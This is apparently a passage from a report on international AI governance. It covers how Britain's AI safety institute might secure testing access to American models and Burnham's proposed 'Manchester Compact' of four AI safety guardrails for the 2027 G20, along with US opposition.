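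Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relied on them might exchange one dependence for another. Even so, having an alternative improves a country's bargaining position, and every abrupt cutoff gives it a reason to leave American technology. The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation* quotes Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, who said the models' progress had made the administration more eager to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem".

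| Strategy | If Washington bars all foreign users | If Washington delays one country's testers | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More partners | They lose access too | They may pass on some findings | Spreads it |
| American assurance | Its value depends on who is "trusted" | It may not cover testing | Leaves it in place |
| Expertise | Gives Washington a reason to make an exception | Gives Washington a reason to relent | Makes it less one-sided |
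| Law | No hold over a model not sold locally | Companies risk a fine if they refuse access | Reduces it for models on sale |
| Domestic capacity | Services can switch to another model | Testers can practise on open models | Reduces it, slowly |

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham also wants wider rules. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. He has proposed four guardrails:

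- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish technical standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

The United States is the main obstacle. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected global regulation and said he would encourage AI instead of reining it in. Three weeks earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all the G20 members had endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the non-binding principles urge governments not to create new regulatory bodies for AI. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can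 block a text it dislikes. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* observed that a country that hosts most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries that host none.

British officials also have doubts. According to Enikos.gr's summary of a Politico report from early December, few people knew what form the pact would take. Burnham's team worked on the four guardrails over the weekend before he presented them to Parliament. One Labour MP said neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

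Some people in government favour two stages. Members would first agree on technical standards that companies could largely enforce themselves, and only later attempt a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The first stage looks achievable because it needs no new regulator and so fits the Carolina Principles. But Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, did not expect fully formed standards soon, since they take years to develop.

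The timetable is also awkward for Burnham, who told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expected only a speech or something similarly general in Miami, with detailed talks in 2027.

He has possible allies. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. On 3 December, during a visit to India, Narayan said in an interview carried by Asianet Newsable that Britain and India could "lead the way" on international standards. The interview gives only the British side. The next day, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia attended the launch of ten principles for responsible AI at Buckingham Palace. The principles call for human control and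 for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

Even if all the G20 members signed the compact, it might not protect AISI from another cutoff. Burnham's outline calls for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but it doesn't specify that those experts may be foreign. An American auditor could meet that requirement while AISI waited for the model. To protect its access, Britain would need the text to specify that other governments' institutes can test models too, and how soon.
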